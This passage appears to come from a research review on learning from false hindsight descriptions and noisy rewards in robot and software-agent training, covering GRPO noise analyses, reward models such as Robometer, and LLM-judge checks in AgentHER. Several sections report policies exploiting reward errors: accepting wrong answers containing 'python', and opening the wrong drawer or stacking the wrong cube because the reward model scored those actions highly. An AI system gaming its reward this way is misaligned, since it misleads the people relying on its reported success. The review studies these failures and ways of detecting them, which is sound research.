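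After 20 steps on the LIBERO-PRO Goal suite, an adapted version of an earlier method that imitates relabelled rollouts had a success rate of 1.5%, compared with 22.8% for GRPO and 29.1% for Learning from Hindsight. The methods differ in several ways, so we can't attribute the gap to the reward query alone.

In the physical-robot experiment, a Franka arm put the green container in the bowl 56% of the time after 160 rollouts, compared with 22% for GRPO. The arm's policy had first learned nine other tasks from 20 demonstrations each, and it often grabbed the tape regardless of the instruction. The size of the difference is uncertain because the researchers trained each method only once, and the percentages match 18 and 7 successes in 32 test rollouts.

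A person judged the original task throughout the physical experiment. A mistaken VLM could therefore give false rewards for tasks such as moving the tape, but it couldn't directly reward a failure to move the green container. Learning from Hindsight may be less safe in settings where a VLM also judges the original task.

### Shuffling the instructions

The most direct test of false descriptions used the simulated task "close the microwave". The initial policy never succeeded, and training with GRPO alone left its success rate at zero. Learning from Hindsight relabelled failures with instructions such as "Put the mug inside the microwave" and "Pull the microwave door open", and the policy eventually closed the microwave 94% of the time.

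Xu and colleagues then shuffled the hindsight instructions across groups but kept the rollouts, rewards and advantages the same. The robot might now receive a reward for moving a mug under the instruction to open the microwave door. Success fell from 94% to 0%. The movements and the variation in reward had not changed, so the policy must have relied on the match between instructions and behaviour.

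The test covers only one task at an extreme level of error, so it doesn't show what would happen if 5% or 20% of the instructions were false. Some shuffled instructions may also have been true by chance, because different groups can do the same thing. Shuffling eliminated the benefit of relabelling, but because GRPO alone also scored zero, the test can't show whether shuffled labels are worse than no relabelling.

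### Wrongly granted and wrongly withheld rewards

Reward models make both kinds of error. In examples from Lee and colleagues, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave full marks to a robot that held a toy monkey above a towel without clearly placing it there, and only two out of five to a robot that had opened a drawer.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse what random errors do to GRPO. Let *r* be the share of real successes that receive a reward and *q* the share of failures that do. The difference between the average advantages of successes and failures is

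$$\frac{r-q}{\sigma},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If *r* is greater than *q*, the policy moves towards real success. If they are equal, it has no direction to learn in, and if *q* is greater, it moves towards failure. In experiments with a small language model writing Python code, the outcome changed at the predicted point.

GRPO can therefore learn from a reward function that would mislead behaviour cloning. For the earlier relabeller with 90% detection and 10% false reports, *r* − *q* is 0.8 however rare door openings are, so GRPO favours opening the door. This assumes that the relabeller is equally likely to accept any failure. If it accepts 95% of the episodes that stop at the handle, stopping there earns more reward than opening the door, even if its overall false-positive rate is low.

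Random false rewards seem to lower scores somewhat more than random missing ones in language-model experiments. Gupta and Joshi report results from Rad and colleagues with *r* − *q* fixed at 0.3. The model scored 16.0 when most errors were missing rewards and 14.6 when most were false rewards, compared with 20.8 without errors. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a language model trained with GRPO. With a 10% error rate, the model's average score fell from 48.4 to 47.8 when rewards were wrongly withheld and to 46.8 when they were wrongly granted.

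These losses are small. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found that GRPO could tolerate quite frequent errors in coding tasks. When they reversed all the rewards in 20% of groups, performance was within one percentage point of training without errors, although the uncertainty was larger than one point. Reversing rewards for individual rollouts appeared to do more harm than reversing them for whole groups. They caution that their experiments don't settle whether false or missing rewards are worse in general.

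Errors that a policy can learn to trigger are much more dangerous. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment in which the reward function accepted wrong answers containing the word "python". Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with correct rewards. In the same study, the model didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. A robot could similarly learn to just touch a door's handle if that reliably earned the reward for opening the door.

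Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, compared the two errors in embodied agents. One experiment used *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the agent has to complete a long sequence of actions before it can leave through a door. The agent already received a bonus for exploring unfamiliar states. The researchers added different rewards for following written instructions:

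| Instruction reward | Learning score | Agents that reached the exit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.550 | 100% |
| Correct | 0.608 | 100% |
| Correct, plus small rewards for coming near a target | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Rewards later instructions before earlier ones are complete | 0.051 | 16.7% |

The learning score is higher when the agent earns more reward earlier in training. Huang and colleagues treat an agent that gets no instruction rewards as one missing all of them. Agents given false rewards scored lower than this agent. They sometimes earned false rewards by falling off a cliff close to a target. When the order of instructions didn't matter, agents kept walking to the door without the key they needed to open it.

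But missing rewards did little damage here because the exploration bonus gave the agents another way to learn. Without the bonus or any instruction reward, none reached the exit. When correct instruction rewards were added, all of them did. If an agent has no other useful signal, withholding every reward can be as harmful as giving false ones.

Huang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the asymmetry. A false reward makes the agent seem closer to its goal than it is, because the agent still has to go back and complete the instruction. The policy may then visit more overvalued states, which adds errors. Their analysis shows that false rewards can raise the upper bound on how far a policy falls short of the best one, while missing rewards don't. A higher bound doesn't mean every policy will perform worse, and the researchers acknowledge that their difficult tasks may exaggerate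 the effect.

High precision on test data didn't guarantee good results. In Crafter, a survival game, two reward models had about 98% precision, but agents trained with them scored 9.4 and 10.8, compared with 16.8 for an agent without instruction rewards. Huang and colleagues blame false rewards in situations unlike the test data. False rewards probably weren't the only cause, since the fixed instructions suited the game badly and didn't cover what to do when a zombie attacked.

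Some robot researchers already accept more missing rewards to avoid false ones. *VLAW* (2026) found that a VLM judged too many rollouts successful when asked for a simple yes or no, so the paper counts a rollout as successful only when the VLM gives "yes" a probability above 80%.

### Rewards for acting on the wrong object

An experiment with a physical robot shows the kind of reward-model error that a policy can learn to trigger. *Robometer* (2026) compared its reward model, also called Robometer, with RoboReward while a robot was learning to manipulate a bowl among other objects. RoboReward recognised 6 successes but also accepted 45 failures as successes, often when the robot had handled the wrong object. Robometer recognised 18 successes and accepted no failures. The policy trained with Robometer performed 55% better after 10,000 training steps.

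Robometer's accuracy in that experiment didn't carry over to every task. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, used it to train a simulated robot to open the middle of several drawers. Before training, the robot succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the upper drawer instead 14.1% of the time. After training, the rates changed as follows:

| Reward used for training | Correct drawer | Wrong drawer |
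|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| Simulator's record of the correct drawer | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

The policy trained with Robometer was also learning to open the wrong drawer, though the success rate alone would suggest that Robometer was working. Training with the simulator's correct reward shows that this side effect was avoidable.

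Robometer gave correct drawer openings an average score of 0.64 and wrong ones 0.61, compared with an average of 0.32 for all rollouts. Training makes behaviours more common when they score above the alternatives. Most failed rollouts made little progress and scored badly, so the policy replaced them with both correct and wrong openings. The same could happen in Learning from Hindsight if a new instruction names the middle drawer and the reward query accepts rollouts that open the upper one.

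The problem was not obvious from Robometer's overall accuracy. It ranked a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, because most failures were easy to recognise. But it ranked a success above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing.

Luo and colleagues also asked the robot to stack a bright red cube when a similar red cube was nearby. In one arrangement, Robometer gave wrong stacks an average score of 0.67 and correct stacks 0.55, and training raised the rate of wrong stacks from 20% to 69%. When the cubes swapped places, correct stacks scored higher and training eliminated the wrong ones. The researchers had predicted both results from the untrained policy's scores.

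To test whether the score for moving the wrong cube caused the problem, the researchers returned that cube to its starting position in the simulator before making the images for Robometer. The images then no longer showed a completed stack when the wrong cube had been moved. In the arrangement where wrong stacks had previously reached 69%, training with this change eliminated them, and correct stacks rose from 19% to 82%.

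The drawer result also held on a physical robot. Policies trained in simulation with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of 120 trials, compared with 8.3% before training and 10.0% for policies trained with the simulator's correct reward. The Robometer policies' success rate still rose from 10.8% to 17.5%.

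## Whether more accurate descriptions produce better instruction following

Label accuracy is a limited guide to how well a policy will follow instructions, just as a reward model can be accurate on average and still teach a robot to open the wrong drawer. In the lifting experiment, Sumers and colleagues found that precision predicted success better than accuracy did. Four other projects report both label quality and policy success, and their results seem to conflict. In two, noisier labels made policies worse, but *CAST* roughly doubled its policies' success even though 30% to 40% of its labels were wrong.

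### How the four projects measured accuracy and success

Cideron and colleagues tested HIGhER in a grid world where the agent has to fetch one of ten objects. Each object has a shade, size, colour and type, so an instruction might be "Fetch a tiny light blue ball". The researchers could deliberately add errors to the labels because a program could identify the object the agent had picked up.

*Robotic Skill Acquisition via Instruction Augmentation with Vision-Language Models* (Xiao, Chan and colleagues, 2022) introduced DIAL, which uses CLIP to label robot demonstrations. Operators remotely controlled a robot to record 80,000 demonstrations of kitchen tasks. People described 2,800 of them (3.5%), and the researchers fine-tuned CLIP on these descriptions. CLIP then compared the first and last images of each demonstration with 18,719 candidate sentences, some written by people and some by the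 language model GPT-3. Human raters judged whether the sentences CLIP chose for a sample of 50 demonstrations were factually accurate. The trained policies attempted 60 instructions absent from their training data, in about 80 trials each.

NILS, the system described in *Scaling Robot Policy Learning via Zero-Shot Labeling with Foundation Models*, tracks how objects move and change, then uses a language model to infer what task would explain the changes. Human evaluators compared its labels with videos of 288 tasks. They accepted 84% of the labels when NILS was given the start and end of each task, and 66% when it had to detect them. The researchers tested policies in simulation, on two tasks with a physical arm, and on twelve tasks in a toy kitchen.

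*CAST* gives recordings of navigation robots both hindsight labels and counterfactual ones. A counterfactual label names something the robot could have done at some point in the recording, such as turning left towards a door instead of right. A separate policy generates a short sequence of actions to match the label, and training pairs the label with those actions instead of the recorded ones. Counterfactual labels are therefore not false hindsight descriptions, even though they name things the robot didn't do. Eleven judges each checked 20 labels of each kind. The trained policies attempted 27 instructions five times each.

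| Training labels | Number of labels | Label accuracy | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIGhER, half of all attributes wrong | Not reported | 6% | About 80% of the level with perfect labels |
| DIAL, ten labels per demonstration | 800,000 | 57.0% | 35.0% |
| DIAL, confidence of at least 0.1 | 128,422 | 61.9% | 40.0% |
| DIAL, three labels per demonstration | 240,000 | 65.3% | 48.8% |
| DIAL, one label per demonstration | 80,000 | 68.0% | 50.0% |
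| DIAL, confidence of at least 0.2 | 38,516 | 68.8% | 60.0% |
| DIAL, confidence of at least 0.3 | 17,013 | 76.0% | 56.3% |
| Gemini's labels, simulated arm | Same recordings as NILS | 16% | 0% |
| NILS, simulated arm | Same recordings as Gemini | 84% | 2.8% |
| NILS, kitchen, ambiguous episodes dropped | Not reported | Not reported | 47% |
| NILS, kitchen, ambiguous episodes kept | Not reported | Not reported | 28% |
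| CAST, hindsight labels only | 65,000 | About 60% | 17% |
| CAST, counterfactual labels added | 151,000 | About 60% and 70% | 50% |

The accuracy figures can be compared only within a project. The 6% for HIGhER is the share of labels with all four attributes right. The judges in *CAST* rejected a label if it was wrong about the objects, the robot's motion or the relation between them. They also rejected a counterfactual label if the generated path would have hit something. DIAL's raters judged factual accuracy without these separate criteria.

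The projects also train different policies, so one with worse labels could easily get better results because its network is better. When *CAST* trained a simpler network on the same labels as its main model, the simpler network succeeded in 44 of 135 trials, compared with 68 for the main model.

### Changing only the labels

The clearest evidence comes from experiments that change only the descriptions. Cideron and colleagues used a program that relabelled failed episodes correctly, then replaced each of the four attributes in a label with a wrong one at a fixed probability. At a probability of 50%, only about 6% of the labels (0.5<sup>4</sup>) were entirely correct, but the agent still performed about 80% as well as one with perfect labels. Even at an error probability of 80%, when about one label in 600 was entirely correct, the agent did better than one without relabelling.

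These labels were more useful than the 6% suggests. At the 50% setting, the average label still had two of its four attributes right, and 1.7 attributes are enough on average to pick out an object in this environment. The errors were also random, so if a colour has several possible wrong replacements, "blue" will still be the most common colour word in labels for blue objects.

The agent's tolerance for false labels may have another explanation, because the paper describes rewards inconsistently. According to the abstract, a relabelled episode gets a positive reward, but the algorithm recalculates the reward under the new instruction. If the experiment used the environment's own test to recalculate it, episodes with false labels would have received no reward, and the agent's tolerance for them would be much less surprising.

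In a second test, Cideron and colleagues switched on their learned label generator when it was about 0%, 20% or 50% accurate. The final success rate was the same each time. But the generator kept improving during training, and the agent relied on it less over time. Excluding episodes that ran out of time, relabelled episodes fell from 40% of the stored experience at first to 15% after five million steps, when real successes made up 60%. The early false labels therefore had time to lose their influence. The researchers warn that a poorly trained generator might do harm in other environments.

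The NILS project made a similar comparison with behaviour cloning, training the same kind of policy on the same recordings with labels from Gemini, NILS or people. In simulation, the policy trained on Gemini's labels grasped the right object in 11% of trials, compared with 29.6% for NILS. Both policies' success rates were too close to zero to be informative. The paper gives 41.7% as the average for human labels, but its figures for the three tasks average 35.3%.

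On the physical arm, the policy trained on NILS labels succeeded in 19 of 30 trials, and the one trained on human labels succeeded in 18. Thirty trials are too few to detect a small difference. The human labels also had errors, including a link to a YouTube video in place of an instruction.

These comparisons support the common expectation that much better labels produce better policies. The real-robot test by Holk and colleagues also supports it, because their policy did best after they corrected the wrong instructions.

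### More labels for the same demonstrations

Xiao and colleagues varied how many labels CLIP attached to each of the 80,000 demonstrations. Going from one label each to ten raised the number of true labels from about 54,000 to 456,000 and the number of false ones from about 26,000 to 344,000. The recordings were the same, but the policy's success rate fell from 50% to 35%, so the extra true labels evidently didn't make up for the extra false ones.

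The other three sets used a confidence threshold, so a demonstration could receive several labels or none. The threshold of 0.2 produced about the same accuracy as one label per demonstration (68.8% and 68.0%), but its success rate was ten points higher. Forcing CLIP to label every demonstration may have produced errors that did more harm, though the difference is only 8 successes in 80 trials.

Across all six sets, label accuracy and success have a correlation of about 0.88. But accuracy also has a correlation of −0.94 with the logarithm of the number of labels, because CLIP's later suggestions were worse. Only 20% of its twentieth choices were accurate. With six policies and two quantities this closely correlated, we can't estimate a separate effect for each. The accuracy figures are also rough. For one label per demonstration, raters judged 50 labels, which gives a standard error of nearly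 seven percentage points.

The kitchen experiment with NILS, which compared discarding ambiguous episodes with keeping every suggested answer, shows a similar trade-off. The researchers tested each policy three times on 12 tasks:

| Labels | Tasks completed, out of 36 | Instruction understood, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 20 | 32 |
| NILS, ambiguous episodes discarded | 17 | 30 |
| NILS, every answer kept | 10 | 21 |

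The second column counts attempts at the right task, including those the robot failed to finish. Keeping every answer lowered this count by nine, and eight of the nine lost attempts involved the doors of the microwave, oven and fridge. For example, the policy never attempted the right task when told to "close the oven", though it had done so all three times when trained without the ambiguous episodes. It had no trouble with instructions to move the pot. Perhaps the wrong answers mostly confused one appliance with another, or opening with closing, but the paper doesn't report which labels were ambiguous.

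A separate multiple-choice test gives some idea of how the label mixture changed. On the kitchen recordings, NILS's answer included the right task in 80% of episodes, but in about 19% it also included a wrong one, leaving 61% where it gave only the right task. If the other 20% each received a single wrong answer, discarding the ambiguous episodes would leave 61 true labels and 20 false ones per 100 episodes, an accuracy of 75%. Keeping every answer would give 80 true labels and 39 false ones, nearly doubling the false labels while lowering accuracy only to 67%.

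### What the CAST comparison changed

*CAST* compared a policy trained on hindsight labels alone with one trained on hindsight and counterfactual labels together. The second policy did much better, even though many of its labels were false. This result isn't a counterexample to the idea that more accurate labels help, because both policies learned from the same hindsight labels and the experiment didn't compare accurate labels with inaccurate ones.

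The detailed results add up to 68 successes in 135 trials with the counterfactual labels and 23 without them. This gap is wider than the 27% improvement reported in the paper's text, and the increase is closer to threefold than to the doubling reported in its abstract. The baseline policy, trained on hindsight labels alone, succeeded in only 17% of trials even though 60% of those labels were accurate. The researchers observed that it largely ignored the instruction and moved in whatever way the scene suggested.

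They explain the improvement with a measure from information theory. Let *o* be what the robot sees, ℓ the instruction and *a* the action. The mutual information $I(a;\ell\,|\,o)$ is how much the instruction reduces uncertainty about the action for a robot that can already see the scene. The paper derives the bound

$$I(a;\ell\,|\,o) \ge H(\ell^a\,|\,o) - H(\ell^a\,|\,\ell,o).$$

Here $\ell^a$ is a simple command that summarises the action, such as "turn left", and *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is large if the training data contain several different actions for the same scene. The second is small if the instruction determines which of those actions to take. Counterfactual labels raise the first term, and false labels raise the second.

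Variety can sometimes matter more than accuracy under this measure. Suppose a robot can turn left or right at a junction:

| Recorded turns | Accuracy of the labels | Information in the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| All left | 100% | 0 bits |
| 90% left, 10% right | 100% | 0.47 bits |
| Half left, half right | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| Half left, half right | 60% | 0.03 bits |

In this example, the balanced data with some false labels are more informative than the unbalanced data with perfect labels. A policy can reproduce every recorded action in the first row while ignoring the instruction.

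The measure has a serious gap because it depends on whether the labels are consistent rather than whether they are true. If every left turn were labeled "turn right" and every right turn "turn left", the instruction would carry a full bit of information about the turn, but the policy would go the wrong way every time. More variety can make a policy's actions depend on its instructions, but the policy still has to learn from the labels what those instructions mean.

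*CAST* tests whether adding counterfactual labels helps, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of variety because the added labels were also somewhat more accurate and came with about 86,000 new action sequences. A cleaner comparison would add the same number of examples without giving the robot any new choices.

Nor does every kind of variety help. Xiao and colleagues also expanded their instructions without looking at the images:

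| Additional instructions | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 42.5% |
| Random changes to the instruction's vector | 33.8% |
| Instructions proposed by GPT-3 | 30.0% |
| Words replaced with synonyms | 27.5% |
| Sentences chosen by CLIP from the images | 60.0% |

Most of the synonyms kept the original meaning, though a few were odd, such as "chalice" for a bowl. Different words for the same action don't give the policy a new distinction to learn, but CLIP's labels could add one, such as the difference between the left can and the right can.

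The accurate human descriptions also seem to have made CLIP's labels more useful. When training included the operators' original commands but no human descriptions, CLIP's labels raised success only from 33.8% to 36.7%. With the 5,600 human descriptions included, the labels raised it from 42.5% to 60.0%. A small set of reliable descriptions may help a policy learn from a larger, unreliable set, but the researchers didn't test why the combination worked.

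### Errors that leave most of a description true

A label can fail an accuracy check because of one wrong detail. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, the robot placed a green can in a white bowl. One of CLIP's suggested labels correctly mentioned the can and the bowl but wrongly described the can as close to a water bottle. This label could mislead a policy about the can's location, but it still teaches the policy to put a can in a bowl.

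Most errors in *CAST* were also partial, in that the label included a real landmark and a real movement but got the relation between them wrong. A filtering step had removed labels that clearly contradicted the direction of travel. If the 40% of hindsight labels that failed had all given the wrong one of two directions, the labels would have been almost worthless, as in the last row of the junction example.

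The judges' scores are evidence of where the errors lay, but it is conjecture that these errors did less harm, because the researchers didn't train separate policies on labels with wrong relations and labels with wrong objects. The nearest test is by Cideron and colleagues, who found that labels with only some correct attributes still helped. They used a small grid world with random errors, so their result gives limited support for the claim about an outdoor robot.

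The labelling models in DIAL and CAST had few chances to describe a failed task as completed. DIAL's operators had discarded failed demonstrations before labelling, and CAST's navigation robot always goes somewhere, so there is always a real movement to describe. HIGhER does relabel failed episodes, but its noise test added errors only to the object's attributes, so it doesn't cover invented actions. A policy that tolerates labels with a water bottle in the wrong place may not tolerate the label "open the door" on a recording in which the door stays shut.

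### Tests that don't need the instruction

False labels may also seem harmless because the test instructions don't depend on the details the labels got wrong. The results for DIAL fit this explanation. When CLIP attached ten labels to each demonstration instead of one, success on spatial instructions such as "raise the left most can" fell from 62.0% to 37.5%. Success on rephrased versions of familiar tasks rose from 40.0% to 50.0%, although that group was small. A test with only rephrased instructions would not have shown the drop. The researchers didn't break down CLIP's errors by type, so we don't know whether false spatial details caused it.

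Clutter can have the same effect on a test. In *CAST*, robot arms trained with counterfactual labels completed 35 of 60 manipulation trials without distractors, and those trained without the labels completed 32. With other objects on the table, the totals were 35 and 19. (The rows for the first policy add up to 32, so its total may be wrong.) Without distractors, the scene alone usually revealed the task. These policies used existing labels for their original demonstrations, so the experiment shows how the test affects the results and doesn't measure tolerance for false hindsight descriptions.

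Researchers can directly check whether a test depends on language by giving a trained policy the wrong instruction. On the LIBERO tasks, *Encoded but Not in Control* found that corrupted instructions sometimes had little effect. In RoboTwin 2.0, another set of simulated tasks, corrupted instructions reduced the success of all four policies, and random sentences reduced it more than changed nouns did. Success depended more on language in *MESA* (2026), a benchmark that varies the objects and their positions between episodes. When its researchers gave the best policy a random instruction from the benchmark, success dropped substantially, and the policy succeeded only when it happened to guess the real task.

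A study of label accuracy should also report how often the policy succeeds when given random instructions. If random instructions barely reduce success, equal scores for accurate and inaccurate labels don't show that accuracy is unimportant. For example, the policy that Holk and colleagues trained on partly wrong instructions did well on LIBERO-Object, where the scene reveals which object to pick up, but badly once the scene no longer revealed it.

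These results show that some tests can miss a policy's failure to follow language. It is less certain whether this explains the mild effect of false labels in any particular project, because none of the four projects compared the claims its labels got wrong with the policy's performance on those claims.

### The cost of stricter labelling

Stricter labelling usually improves accuracy by discarding labels. In DIAL, raising the confidence threshold from 0.2 to 0.3 increased label accuracy from 68.8% to 76.0% but removed more than half the labels. The success rate fell from 60.0% to 56.3%, a difference of three trials, which is small enough to be chance. The success rate might have risen if the labels had become more accurate without becoming fewer.

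The effect also varied with the type of instruction. Success on spatial tasks fell from 68.0% to 62.0%, while success on tasks that required a new skill, such as moving an object away from the others, rose from 30.8% to 46.2%. Only ten instructions tested new skills. The best threshold may depend on what the robot has to learn, but this experiment is too small to show whether it does.

*CAST* filtered its labels much more heavily. It kept 65,000 of its 320,000 hindsight labels, covering 16,000 of the 65,000 recordings. The researchers didn't train a policy on the unfiltered set, so they can't tell whether discarding four fifths of the labels was worthwhile.

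Waiting for better labels can also waste data. In the grid world, Cideron and colleagues found no advantage in delaying relabelling until the generator had trained on 2,000 successes instead of 1,000. But in the kitchen, the stricter set gave clearly better results. The difference may arise because an agent that keeps practising collects new successes with reliable rewards, whereas a policy that learns from a fixed set of recordings trains on the same false labels throughout. This is also conjecture, since neither project compared the two settings.

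### False labels at controlled rates

The best way to separate the effect of accuracy from those of variety and quantity would be to take one set of correctly labelled recordings, create versions with 0%, 10%, 20% and more of the labels made false, and train a policy on each version. The number of recordings would stay the same, and the researchers could choose whether each false label named the wrong object or an event that never happened.

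Among the robot studies from 2025 and 2026, Holk and colleagues come closest to showing how success depends on label accuracy. They replaced 30% of the instructions in otherwise clean demonstrations. In one version, they mostly relabeled demonstrations that resembled another task, using that task's name. In the other, they divided each task's demonstrations into five clusters and changed labels in only one, to imitate a systematic mistake by an annotator. But they used a single error rate, so their results can't show whether success falls steadily or collapses at some point. Xu and colleagues tested the other extreme by shuffling instructions across all the groups. Ding's noise test in *AgentHER* concerns software agents.

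None of these robot studies trains policies at several rates of false instructions. The 2019 grid-world experiment does, but its labels contain wrong attributes rather than invented actions.

*PAVE* (2026) varies the error rate for a different kind of label. Its robot policy learns partly from its own attempts, which a learned critic has labelled. The researchers flipped some of these labels at random and left the human demonstrations unchanged:

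| Share of labels flipped | Success on LIBERO-Plus | Success on a second, randomised benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.0% | 45.2% |
| 10% | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| 20% | 82.7% | 41.1% |

Mislabeling 10% of the data lowered scores by about three percentage points on each benchmark, and mislabeling another 10% lowered them by about one more. The decline is fairly gentle, but correct demonstrations probably limited the damage. The labels also weren't instructions, so the policy wasn't learning a wrong meaning for a sentence. The researchers caution that systematic errors on rare situations are a different risk from randomly flipped labels.

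The type of policy may also matter. *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2026) trained policies to close a box using language labels attached to imperfect demonstrations. One control shuffled the labels, which kept them concise but broke their connection to the behaviour. Another kept the meaning but made the wording longer and more varied. The researchers conclude that policies that compute an action in one pass benefit most from accurate labels, while diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing random noise, tolerate noisier or wordier ones. False labels can still harm diffusion policies, as they did with the kitchen policy that could no longer follow "close the oven".

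## How false descriptions are detected and removed

Every way of detecting a false description compares it with another source: the relabeller's own confidence, a second model's opinion, the recorded observations, the state of the environment, a new attempt at the task or a person's judgement. A false claim goes undetected if that source contains the same mistake or has no information about the claim. AgentHER, Ding's system for software agents, combines several of these checks, and Ding measured how many invalid labels remained when some of the checks were removed. One of his published examples is a doubtful label that both of the system's judges accepted.

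### The four stages of AgentHER

The main experiments use WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on websites such as a shop, a forum and GitLab, where programmers manage software projects. Ding collected 3,000 failed attempts by an agent built on GPT-3.5 Turbo, along with 500 successful ones. Each failure goes through four stages:

1. A failure detector decides what kind of failure it was and whether the attempt contains anything worth relabelling. It also assigns a weight between 0 and 1, which is low for serious errors such as invented observations, and discards attempts that score below 0.3.
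2. An outcome extractor lists what the agent achieved and what it observed.
3. A relabeller, GPT-4o mini, turns this list into a new instruction and states its confidence. If the confidence is at least 0.5, a model from a different family, Qwen2.5-72B, reads the instruction and the trajectory and gives its own score, which must also reach 0.5. The relabeller gets up to three tries.
4. A program converts the result into training data. Some of it is for imitation. The rest consists of preference pairs, which keep the trajectory fixed and train the model to prefer the new instruction over the original one as a description of it. The weight from the first stage determines how much each example counts.

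The early stages remove many attempts that contain little to describe. In 363 of the WebArena failures, the agent repeated one action at least three times. Only 21.5% of these received an accepted label, compared with 78.4% of the other failures.

### A doubtful label that both judges accepted

In one WebArena task, the agent had to list every open issue (a recorded bug or request) that was assigned to the user on a GitLab project and had not been updated in the last 30 days. The agent opened the page of open issues assigned to the user, which listed 11 with their labels and dates. It then filtered for issues updated *within* the last 30 days and got 8. It answered that there were 8 open issues, all recent, and no stale ones.

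If 11 issues were open and 8 were recent, the other 3 were the ones the user wanted. The agent missed them because it filtered for the wrong group. The failure detector accepted the agent's account, recording that no issue matched the request and that the agent had collected the data correctly. It gave the attempt a weight of 0.82.

The relabeller then wrote a new instruction to list all open issues assigned to the user, with their labels and last-updated dates. The two judges scored it 0.86 and 0.91 because the site had returned 11 issues with the required details.

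Whether this description is false depends on what "list" means. If it means displaying the issues on the screen, the agent did that in its first step. But someone who asks an agent to list their issues normally wants the list in the answer, and the agent's answer gave only the total, 8. On that reading, the trajectory doesn't contain the outcome in the instruction, so the description is false.

The second reading matters more for training, because the model learns from the whole trajectory, including the answer. From this example, it would learn to answer a request for all open issues by filtering some out and reporting the wrong total. Masking the unnecessary filter step, as Li and colleagues do with irrelevant actions, would still leave the wrong answer. It would be better to cut the recording after the first step and label that step with something like "open the page of issues assigned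 to me".

The gap is smaller in a second example, from ToolBench, a benchmark for agents that call online services. The new instruction asks for the best-rated Italian restaurant in Hangzhou with a vegan menu. The judges' stated reason for accepting it is that the agent found one rated at least 4.5, but another could have been rated higher.

### Confidence thresholds

A confidence threshold removes labels to which the relabeller assigned low confidence. This was effective for Sumers and colleagues because Flamingo, when given worked examples, was less confident in its wrong answers. But a threshold can't remove errors made with high confidence, and a model that expects an event to happen may be highly confident that it did. The GitLab label, for example, would have passed even a threshold of 0.85.

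AgentHER prompts the relabeller to write an instruction that would make the trajectory a "PERFECT, SUCCESSFUL execution" and then to give a confidence score, which may encourage it to rate its own instruction generously. The relabeller also works from the extracted list instead of the full trajectory. If the list wrongly records a booking as cancelled, an instruction to cancel that booking matches the list perfectly and can get a high score.

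Despite these weaknesses, removing the threshold did more damage than removing any other check in Ding's ablation, which tested the system with parts taken out. The share of accepted labels that human annotators rated invalid rose from 2.9% to 15.0%. As the algorithm is written, the second judge uses the same threshold, so setting it to zero also stops that judge from rejecting anything. With the relabeller's threshold but no second judge, the share was 5.9%. Most of the reduction therefore came from the relabeller's own score, and the second judge roughly halved the remaining share of invalid labels.

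### Facts before goals

AgentHER extracts facts before writing the new instruction so that the relabeller can base the instruction on them. The extraction prompt allows only what the observations directly show and forbids inference. This should exclude the false claim in the earlier hotel-booking example, unless the extractor copies the agent's closing message into the list of achievements.

The extractor can also introduce false claims by leaving information out. Ding offers a cheaper version that uses fixed rules instead of a language model. The rules count every substantial observation without an error as an achievement and keep only its first 200 characters. If a long page begins with "Cancel your order" and has a notice further down that the order has already shipped, the rules would keep the heading and drop the notice about shipping. In an earlier version of the experiments, which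 trained and tested on the same 812 tasks, switching to these rules raised the share of invalid labels from 2.3% to 5.9% and lowered the agent's success rate from 27.8% to 26.0%.

A complete list of facts doesn't solve the problem either. The GitLab list could correctly include both the 11 open issues and the 8 recent ones, and someone would still have to notice that the agent's answer used the wrong number.

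### A second judge

The second judge in AgentHER has more information than the relabeller because it reads the trajectory itself. It is prompted to accept an instruction only if the observations unambiguously support every claim. It can therefore catch mistakes in the extracted list, unless it makes the same mistakes itself.

As with automatic rewards, using a model from another company reduces this risk less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o mini and a newer Qwen model. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first supported the second, contradicted it or did neither, a task similar to checking a description against observations. The reference answer for each pair was the majority opinion of 100 people.

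Kohli measured how strongly the models' errors coincided and converted the result into an effective number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

Here *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. By the same formula, two judges are equivalent to 1.4. All nine agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on 0.02%. Models from the same family were only slightly more correlated than models from different families, and the three most similar pairs of models were all from different families.

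Some of these errors may come from ambiguous sentences that people also disagreed on. But even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, Kohli found that the nine judges provided only as much information as 2.7 independent judges would.

A two-judge check catches fewer false labels when the judges tend to make the same errors. Suppose each judge accepts 10% of false labels. Both will accept 10 of every 1,000 false labels if their errors are independent, but about 45 if the correlation of 0.39 applies to these errors.

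The problem may be worse with better models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. The models were 91–93% accurate, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had similarly found more correlation among accurate models, though it also found more among models from the same developer.

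Hossain and colleagues found much less overlap when they paired a leading model with a small open-weight model, which anyone can download. The average correlation was 0.07 on one of their two datasets. But the small models were only about 66% accurate on that dataset, so requiring their agreement would also reject many correct labels.

Changing the type of judge doesn't necessarily help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a different class of judge, and found that the two types' errors were still correlated. The language models made nearly all the same confident errors as one decision model.

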